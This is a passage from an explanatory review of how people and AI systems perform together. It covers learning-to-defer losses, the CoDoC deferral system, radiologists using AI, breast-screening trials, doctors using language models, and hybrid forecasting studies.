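For larger problems, developers minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count that lets training improve a model in small steps. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 among all the answers, and p is the share each receives. The surrogate loss for a case is

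−log p(right answer) − 1(h = y) × log p(defer).

The first term favours the right answer, and the second favours deferral on cases that the person got right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the shares settle at

p(answer) = P(answer right) / (1 + P(person right))

p(defer) = P(person right) / (1 + P(person right)).

If the most likely answer has a 60% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance, the shares are 0.33 and 0.44, so the system defers to the person, as the best rule requires.

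A surrogate with this property is "Bayes-consistent", but the guarantee may not help a model that can draw only simple boundaries. Mozannar and colleagues constructed an example in which earlier methods all missed a perfect pair of straight boundaries, and proposed a surrogate that can find such pairs. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) then identified surrogates with both guarantees. Mao, Mohri and Zhong's *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extended these results, under some assumptions, to systems that choose among several human or AI experts.

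With several experts, the best rule picks the one with the lowest expected cost. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes a consultation fee in that cost:

expected cost of an expert = expected prediction loss + fee.

Suppose an AI is free and wrong 30% of the time, a nurse is wrong 20% of the time and charges a fee equivalent to 0.02 errors, and a specialist is wrong 5% of the time and charges a fee equivalent to 0.20 errors. Adding each error rate to the fee gives 0.30 for the AI, 0.22 for the nurse and 0.25 for the specialist, so the case should go to the nurse. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) applies similar routing to choices of action, including in teams whose members have different strengths.

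### CoDoC in medical imaging

Hospitals often buy diagnostic AI as a finished product that they cannot retrain. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, leaves such an AI unchanged and trains only the rule for when to defer to a clinician. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained this rule on the AI's score for each past case, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. CoDoC does not use the images.

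CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score the AI gives. It typically accepts the AI's result when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinicians in between. Few people who attend screening have the disease, so a handful of cases could shift the cut-offs a lot. To limit this, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

The table gives sensitivity, the share of sick people correctly flagged, followed by specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared.

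| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers with arbitration | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, third AI | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, fifth AI | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

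On the UK data, CoDoC would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 48 under normal practice, while finding as many cancers. It would also have cut human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The US result is less certain because the test set had only about 30 cancers.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two best, which were already much more accurate than the radiologists. To see whether any rule based on confidence could have helped these two, the researchers fitted one directly to the test cases and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule brought almost no improvement. Radiologists may still have been right on some cases that these systems got wrong, but the scores were almost no help in identifying those cases.

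Other medical systems aim to send fewer cases to doctors. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, considered the model's uncertainty when deciding which patients to refer. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, their method referred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for ordinary learning to defer, at the same F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at early liver fibrosis. Splitting cases between them cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

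### Prediction sets

In deferral, only one partner handles each case, but both can contribute if the AI narrows the options to a shortlist, called a prediction set, and the person chooses from it. Developers often build this set with conformal prediction. They take past cases with known answers and find a score that, say, 95% of the right answers reached. For a new case, the AI lists every option that reaches this score. If new cases resemble the old ones, the list contains the right answer about 95% of the time.

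If the person has to choose from the list, then

team's accuracy = P(right answer is listed) × P(person picks it if it is listed).

Suppose the AI's top answer is right 80% of the time and the person alone is right 75% of the time. If the AI's list of possible answers contains the right one 95% of the time, and the person picks it from those lists 90% of the time, the team is right 85.5% of the time. Shorter lists make the choice easier but leave out the right answer more often. If the lists contained the right answer only 85% of the time, the person would have to pick it more than 94% of the time when it was there for the team to beat the AI.

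With this design, people don't have to judge when to trust the AI, but they also can't choose the right answer if the AI has left it out of their options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) applies the idea to tasks with a series of choices and finds that people decide better. That result alone shows only that people do better with the AI than without it, not that they outperform the AI working alone.

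In the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, people who saw a fixed shortlist of the AI's answers did not clearly outperform the AI.

### Language models

Training a language model for the team would mean scoring the person's final decision after a conversation, which is slower and more expensive than scoring the model's own answer. The two scores can favor different models. In *CentaurBench*, the model that did a task best was usually not the best at guiding another worker through it.

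*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* instead trains a model to explain how uncertain a diagnosis is and why, which could help a doctor. Medical experts worked on 200 cases with the resulting system, ConfiDx, which is based on Llama 3.1. Alone, the experts did better than ConfiDx at diagnosing, explaining the diagnosis, recognising uncertainty and explaining it. With its help, they improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertainty, 14.6% at explaining diagnoses and 26.3% at explaining uncertainty. These gains count as complementarity because the experts already outperformed ConfiDx, but their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate.

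ConfiDx gave useful warnings. It disagreed with 28 of the experts' 38 wrong initial diagnoses and with only 14 of their 162 right ones. When it disagreed, the expert was therefore wrong two-thirds of the time, but ConfiDx did not necessarily give the right diagnosis.

### People and cases that change

Most of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated people or old records:

| Work | Source of the human answers |
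|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Separately trained models standing in for people |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Artificial experts, and labels drawn from past crowd workers |
| Wilder and colleagues | Past answers from volunteers and pathologists |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | Past decisions by radiologists |

In these studies, the trained rule never actually deferred a case to a person. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe CoDoC's results as theoretical for this reason in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a prospective screening study that did spare radiologists from reading the low-risk mammograms. That study found more cancers but also recalled more women.

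People's accuracy may change under deferral, but the joint loss assumes that it stays the same as in old records. Once the AI handles the easy scans, the ones left for a radiologist are harder and more of them may show disease. The radiologist might then tire sooner, take more care or become quicker to suspect cancer. In the example of 100 scans, the doctor's score on older patients would only have to fall from 57 to 49 for the team with model B to do no better than model A alone. A trial in which doctors receive only the deferred cases could measure this effect.

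Human answers are also scarce, because many datasets record the right answer but not what a particular person would have said. Mozannar and Sontag tested a remedy on images that crowd workers had labeled. They used human answers for 5,000 images to train a model that predicts when a person will err, then applied it to 50,000 others. The resulting team was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the simulated person alone. Separate training reached 95.1%, so it did not achieve complementarity.

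A deferral rule can also treat groups less equally than either partner would alone. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a classifier flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for a simulated expert. When a rule sent each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap grew to 45 points. Joint training did not significantly reduce it.

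Finally, the cases can change. One of the mammography systems became less accurate at a US hospital group whose patients were not in its training data. After the researchers refitted CoDoC's deferral rule to local cases, the AI and radiologists together outperformed either alone. The refitting used 8,783 cases, including 139 cancers. Updating the AI can also require refitting the rule.

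## Doctors working with AI

Most research on deferral uses old records, in which doctors never saw the AI's output. Other studies have given AI to working doctors and measured the results, some with past cases and some with real patients.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; working paper 2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The study's AI, an academic model called CheXpert, gives the probability that an X-ray shows each of several abnormalities. It was trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and its only input is the image.

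Radiologists usually also have the patient's history, such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Privacy rules make these records hard to collect for training an AI. The experiment therefore separately varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the history. Each radiologist worked with and without each kind of help.

Most participants (159) read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before rereading a patient so they would be less likely to remember the case. A further 35 read 50 patients first without AI and then with it. The last two groups show how the same radiologist judges the same patient with and without the AI.

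Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. As in Alur and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, some of a radiologist's advantage over the AI could come from habits the radiologist shares with the specialists. The main results held when the researchers defined the right answer in several other ways.

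The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, which means it gave a patient with an abnormality a higher probability than a patient without one 85% of the time. A formula that made the best use of both the AI's and a radiologist's estimates reached 0.88, so combining them could have helped a little.

Seeing the AI's probabilities did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, so radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the AI's estimates.

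Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's probabilities helped when they were close to zero, meaning that the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and did harm when they were in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

### How the radiologists combined the evidence

Extra information cannot make a perfectly rational person less accurate on average, so the losses must come from how radiologists used it. Agarwal and colleagues modelled this with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

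log-odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds without AI.

A rational radiologist would set both b and d to 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that they had not already got from the X-ray. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. The estimate for b is close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues found for online workers, although the two models differ. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, a form of correlation neglect.

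Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the losses by itself, because it only makes a radiologist move too little in the right direction. Radiologists can move in the wrong direction if they treat the AI's evidence as separate from their own. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who has seen a faint shadow puts the chance at 20%. The AI's estimate is 30%. That is above 10%, so it looks like further evidence of disease, and with the estimated weights the radiologist's figure rises to about 30%. But the AI has probably responded to the same shadow. If the AI usually gives a figure well above 30% when such a shadow is a real abnormality, the radiologist should go below 20% instead.

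The researchers sorted radiologists' readings by how much this mistake would change them, then measured how much the AI had changed the error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as separate | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but further than it should | 52.4% | +0.032 |
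| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost nothing (+0.002), which matches the lack of any average improvement.

### Assigning each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists use AI advice badly, a hospital might do better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best assignment for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. At each level of probability the AI gave, they compared the errors of the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist using the AI. They put the cost of each reading by a radiologist at $10.

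The best policy depends on how much a missed case costs. If it costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's output. The policy with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 a case compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case. Like CoDoC, it sends many of the AI's uncertain cases to people.

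This is a good argument for assigning cases in this setting, but nobody has tried the policy yet, and radiologists' accuracy could change under deferral. The calculation also covers one abnormality at a time, while a radiologist's report has to cover everything on the image. Finally, the conclusion depends on how radiologists behave now. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI, so better training or better presentation of the AI's evidence could reverse the conclusion.

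### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these radiologists, using data from the same research on 140 radiologists and 15 kinds of abnormality. The AI's effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects could noticeably change a radiologist's rank among colleagues.

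Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists gained from AI. Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict it either, although weaker radiologists seemed at first to gain more. When Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and improvement on the same cases, each extra point of unassisted error went with about 0.36 points of extra improvement. But a radiologist who happens to do badly on one set of unassisted readings will tend to do better on the next, with or without AI. When they used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

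Radiologists gained more when the AI's predictions were closer to the right answer, and its errors made them less accurate. A hospital therefore has little reason to give AI only to junior staff, or to assume that senior staff will catch its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. Knowing when they are likely to be wrong may help radiologists judge when to follow the AI's advice.

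### How breast screening works

Studies of breast screening are much larger and involve real patients, with biopsies to confirm the diagnosis. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists separately read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). If either sees something suspicious, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

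Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result but before the next appointment. Some grew quickly, and others were already present but missed. A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone, if the extra ones would never have caused harm. A fall in interval cancers is therefore better evidence than a rise in cancers found that screening has caught dangerous disease earlier.

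Three large studies gave AI to screening radiologists in different ways:

| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) | ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Radiologists and AI read every case |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 | 55,581 |
| Role of AI | Sets number of readers and marks suspicious areas | Tags normal cases and warns of missed ones | Replaces one of two readers |
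| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 | 28.0 and 29.3 |
| Change in initial readings | −44% | None by design | −50% |

The PRAIM rates in the table are adjusted for differences between the groups. Recall rates vary between programmes, so the rates are best compared within each study.

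### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on the MASAI trial, in which women at four Swedish sites had either standard double reading or screening with an AI called Transpara. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score as they read but were supposed to look at the AI's marks only at the end.

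Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, a 29% higher detection rate (95% interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it. The recall rate was 8% higher with AI, but this could be due to chance, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so, although about half of these were the highest grade.

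The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (about 93), a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just below that threshold.

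ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction in later diagnoses (interval cancers), but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so they do not show that AI reduced these cancers. The group screened with AI also had fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, but the researchers present those counts only as a description.

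Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. Here it is calculated as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without it. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen even if some of the extra cancers were harmless. Others may be ones that standard screening would have found at the next appointment, in which case earlier treatment might help. Results from the next round of screening would help distinguish these possibilities.

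### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The software, made by Vara, tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists only after they had judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, so they had to form their own view before seeing the AI's.

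The software displayed 2,233 of these warnings among the 260,739 women screened with AI. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were also correct.

The overall comparison is less certain, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read examinations it had tagged as normal and their usual software for the others. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their planned analysis to adjust for which radiologists read each case and whether the AI had tagged it as normal.

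The adjustment changes the results considerably. Before it, the AI group had a detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000, against 6.0 in the other group, and a recall rate of 44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4. After it, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher (5.7% to 30.8%) and its recall rate was slightly lower. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks, including one with an imaginary treatment, which correctly showed almost no effect. But when the direction of a result depends on the adjustment, the evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial.

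More than half of the adjusted increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that stays within the milk ducts. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. PRAIM is therefore stronger evidence that AI finds more cancers overall than that it finds more of the dangerous ones.

### ScreenTrustCAD and the AI as a separate reader

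MASAI and PRAIM compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. Neither tested AI alone, so the studies can show augmentation but not complementarity. A 29% increase in detection does not show whether AI alone would have found even more cancers, or recalled far too many women.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a study, ScreenTrustCAD, that came closer to the right comparison. Two radiologists and an AI from the company Lunit read every mammogram at a Stockholm hospital without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with access to the AI's findings. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with different first readers.

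| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI and the radiologists each caught cancers the other missed. Of the 269 cancers, both the AI and at least one of the two radiologists flagged 227, the AI alone flagged 19, and only radiologists flagged the other 23.

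Replacing one radiologist with AI improved on standard practice, finding 11 more cancers with 73 fewer recalls. It is harder to judge whether the radiologist and AI together were better than the AI as the only first reader. Together they found 15 more cancers, but they were bound to find at least as many as the AI alone because the arrangement flags every case that either reader flags. They also recalled 680 more women who did not have cancer, about 45 for each extra cancer. By the definition of complementarity, the pair did better only if missing one cancer is at least as bad as recalling about 45 healthy women. Many people would accept that exchange, but it is a judgment about harm that can't be made from the counts alone.

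An AI with a lower threshold would also have flagged more women and probably found more cancers. The study tested only one threshold, so it cannot show whether adding a radiologist is better than lowering the threshold.

The comparison also understates what people contributed to the AI-only arrangement, because two radiologists still decided together whom to recall. It may understate the AI's ability too. Dembrower and colleagues found that these discussions led to a recall less often when the AI had raised the suspicion, and they suggest that radiologists were reluctant to recall a woman whom two colleagues had already cleared. The researchers also could not count cancers that all three readers missed.

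### Leaving cases to the AI

PRAIM gives some idea of what radiologists add on the easiest cases. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 examinations. In a simulation where nobody read the examinations tagged as normal, readings fell by 57% and recalls were 15% lower than in the group without AI, while detection was still 16.7% higher. Automation would save a great deal of work and miss few cancers, but the missed cancers would be serious for those 20 women.

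*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared an AI directly with radiologists on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. Google's system caught 54.1% of the cancers that appeared over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the first radiologist. But the study only simulated replacing the second reader with AI, so it did not test how radiologists would respond.

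When the researchers ran the same system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found that its scores had shifted and had to reset its threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, found that AI alone had an average AUC of about 0.89 across systems, but that the AUC in a new programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A programme would therefore have to test its radiologists and AI on its own patients to find out whether they complement each other.

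### Diagnosis with language models

Language models can use a patient's written history, which CheXpert could not, so they can attempt the whole diagnosis. In the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), fifty American doctors worked through written cases with either conventional resources or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

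The doctors with GPT-4 could have scored much higher by adopting its answers, so this is a clear case of underreliance. However, the comparison was not quite like-for-like, because the researchers wrote careful prompts for the model, while the doctors used it however they liked, without training. The trial is also dated, since it tested a model from 2023.

Later trials produced larger gains. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors harder questions about what to do next for a patient, which often have no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but the results were too uncertain to show which was better. The trial therefore shows augmentation but gives no evidence of complementarity.

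Changing the workflow also seems to help. In the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, doctors using AI did better than those using conventional resources, whether the AI or the doctor gave the first opinion. Both designs made sure doctors considered the AI's full assessment, whereas a doctor using an ordinary chatbot may ask only one narrow question.

Another approach is to train the doctors. Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of teaching on how to use AI, including how to check its answers. In one trial, those who used GPT-4o scored about 71% on written cases, compared with 43% for those who used conventional resources. The model alone scored higher on average, but doctors using it did better than it on about three cases in ten. Both groups had received the training, so the trial measured only the effect of giving trained doctors access to the model.

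Training in AI did not protect doctors from the model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), the same group put deliberate errors into the AI's advice on three of six cases. Doctors who received this advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no such errors. Doctors can reject too much good advice in one trial and accept too much bad advice in another, so simply telling them to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would not solve both problems.

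### What the pooled trials show

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies published up to June 2025 that compared doctors with and without a language model. Only ten qualified, and they measured such different things that each average covers two or three studies:

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of adding a language model | 95% interval |
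|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined diagnosis and treatment score | 2 | +4.9 points | +0.7 to +9.1 |
| Time | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.2 to +5.0 |

The interval for accuracy is so wide that the estimate is almost useless. The average gain in the combined score across two studies is statistically significant, but the result of a new study would probably fall somewhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41.

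In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors using the model did not always outperform it. Wang and colleagues found that language models improved the quality of medical documents, but that roughly 26% to 36% of these documents contained factual errors. A well-written note can be harder to check than a poorly written one, so quality scores could rise while notes become less safe.

### From written cases to patients

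Researchers can use written cases to compare doctors, AI and the two together on the same problem. But written cases also remove much of what a doctor contributes. Someone has already talked to the patient, decided what to examine, ordered tests and left out most of the irrelevant details. The doctor and the model receive the same text, so the doctor has almost no information that the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that even a short history improved radiologists' accuracy, and an actual consultation gives a doctor much more information. Trials with written cases may therefore underestimate how much doctors add.

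Trials may also overestimate how much AI helps. A doctor in a trial has time to read a long answer and no patients waiting. In a clinic, the doctor has to notice that a case needs a second opinion, describe it accurately to the model and act on the answer. If the description contained a mistake, the model's answer would be based on the same mistake.

One large study avoided some of these problems by having the AI check clinicians' work automatically. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. The software, which used an OpenAI model, read the clinician's notes during the visit and warned them only when it found a possible problem. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to independent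 doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. OpenAI took part in the research, and the reviewers could judge only what the clinicians had written down.

This is stronger evidence of augmentation in practice than a higher score on written cases. The study could not test complementarity, because the AI could not see patients without the clinicians. It also did not find a clear difference in how patients fared afterwards. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the diagnosis, so even a real reduction in errors may have little effect on the average outcome.

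Cancer screening has come closer to measuring what matters to patients, because studies can count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one due. But no trial has yet reported whether AI reduces deaths, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Deaths from breast cancer are rare among screened women and may come many years after screening, by which time programmes will probably be using different AI.

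## Forecasting with people and AI

Forecasts of public events are easier to score than most medical decisions. If someone gives a 70% chance that a company will list its shares by March, anyone can check in March whether it did. A person and an AI can also answer the same question on the same day, before the outcome is known.

### The Brier score

Many forecasting studies use the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

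Brier score = (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Some studies add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on yes-or-no questions.

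In this example, the person is less accurate than the AI, but averaging their forecasts beats both:

| | Person | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that happened | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Event that did not happen | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean Brier score | 0.130 | 0.085 | 0.076 |

In general,

score of the average = midpoint of the two scores − ¼ × mean squared gap between the forecasts.

The average therefore beats both forecasters if the mean squared gap between their forecasts is more than twice the difference between their scores. Here the mean squared gap is 0.125 and twice the difference is 0.09, so the condition holds. If the AI's lead grows while the gap stays the same, the average eventually stops beating the AI alone.

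### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran an early large test called the *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. It aimed to combine analysts' judgment with machines that can process far more data. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes SAGE, one of the competing systems. From April to November 2019, 1,085 people recruited online forecast the answers to 398 questions on subjects such as disease, conflict and the price of petrol in Nairobi.

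A control group of 538 people worked on a separate platform without machine forecasts. The other 547 used SAGE, which randomly assigned them to see either historical data alone or historical data with forecasts from simple statistical models. SAGE then pooled the forecasts from its two groups with the models' forecasts. It gave a model the weight of eight average people on questions with a regular data series and four on other questions.

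On a Brier score scale of 0 to 2, SAGE's best method scored 0.3065, an improvement of about 10% over the 0.3398 scored by the best method that used only the control group. The models' direct contribution was small. Applying SAGE's rule for pooling human forecasts to the control group alone would have produced 31% of the improvement. Adding SAGE's own participants brought the total to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts supplied the last 3%. Some of SAGE's participants had seen model forecasts, but adding SAGE's participants also doubled the number of people, so the gain from adding them can't all be attributed to the models.

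Benjamin and colleagues also found that, on questions their strongest model could answer, the pooled forecasts of people who saw model forecasts scored 6% better than those of people who didn't. Adding the models to the pool improved scores by 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself. Model forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. A half-hour lesson on probability and when to trust the models was more clearly useful, improving accuracy by about half a standard deviation.

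The models and the people did well on different questions. Across 153 questions, the best model was slightly less accurate than the best human-only pool, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.3. Such a low correlation is a good opportunity for complementarity, but the researchers found no feature of a question that clearly indicated which would do better, so pooling the forecasts suits this case better than assigning each question to either people or a model. Including models in the pool also let the system cover more questions, because accuracy then fell less when human forecasts were scarce.

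### Consulting a language model

Language models can discuss a question as well as give a numerical forecast. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) tested whether consulting one helps people forecast. In the experiment, 991 people answered six forecasting questions. One group could consult an assistant instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A second group had an assistant instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical forecasts.

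Both groups with the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, so giving an assistant deliberately bad instructions did not remove the benefit. People may have gained from the information in the answers, from having any number as a starting point, or from thinking about the question for longer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, as the review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

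The quality of the advice may still have mattered. One question had an unusually large effect on the results, and without it the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. This comparison was exploratory, and because dropping one question reversed which assistant helped more, six questions can establish little, however many people answer them. The gains are also relative to people with a weaker assistant, so they are evidence only of augmentation.

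### A crowd of models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and co-authors asked whether a group of models could replace a group of people. They took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the median forecast's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. But with only 31 questions, a test could easily miss a real difference.

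Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. The best combinations used models that were accurate and different from one another. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models. A person who is less accurate than an AI system could help it for the same reason.

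### Leaked answers

Developers often test forecasting systems on past events to avoid waiting for new ones. This can leak the answers, because a model may have learned the outcome in training or its search engine may return an article written after the event.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The system led only after a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd, and the result did not hold up on other questions. Another system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked answers in 1.65% of its search results, and a few such leaks could easily produce leads this small.

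*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids the problem by using only questions about events that have not yet happened. In its first results, the best language models were less accurate than superforecasters.

### ForecastBench in 2026

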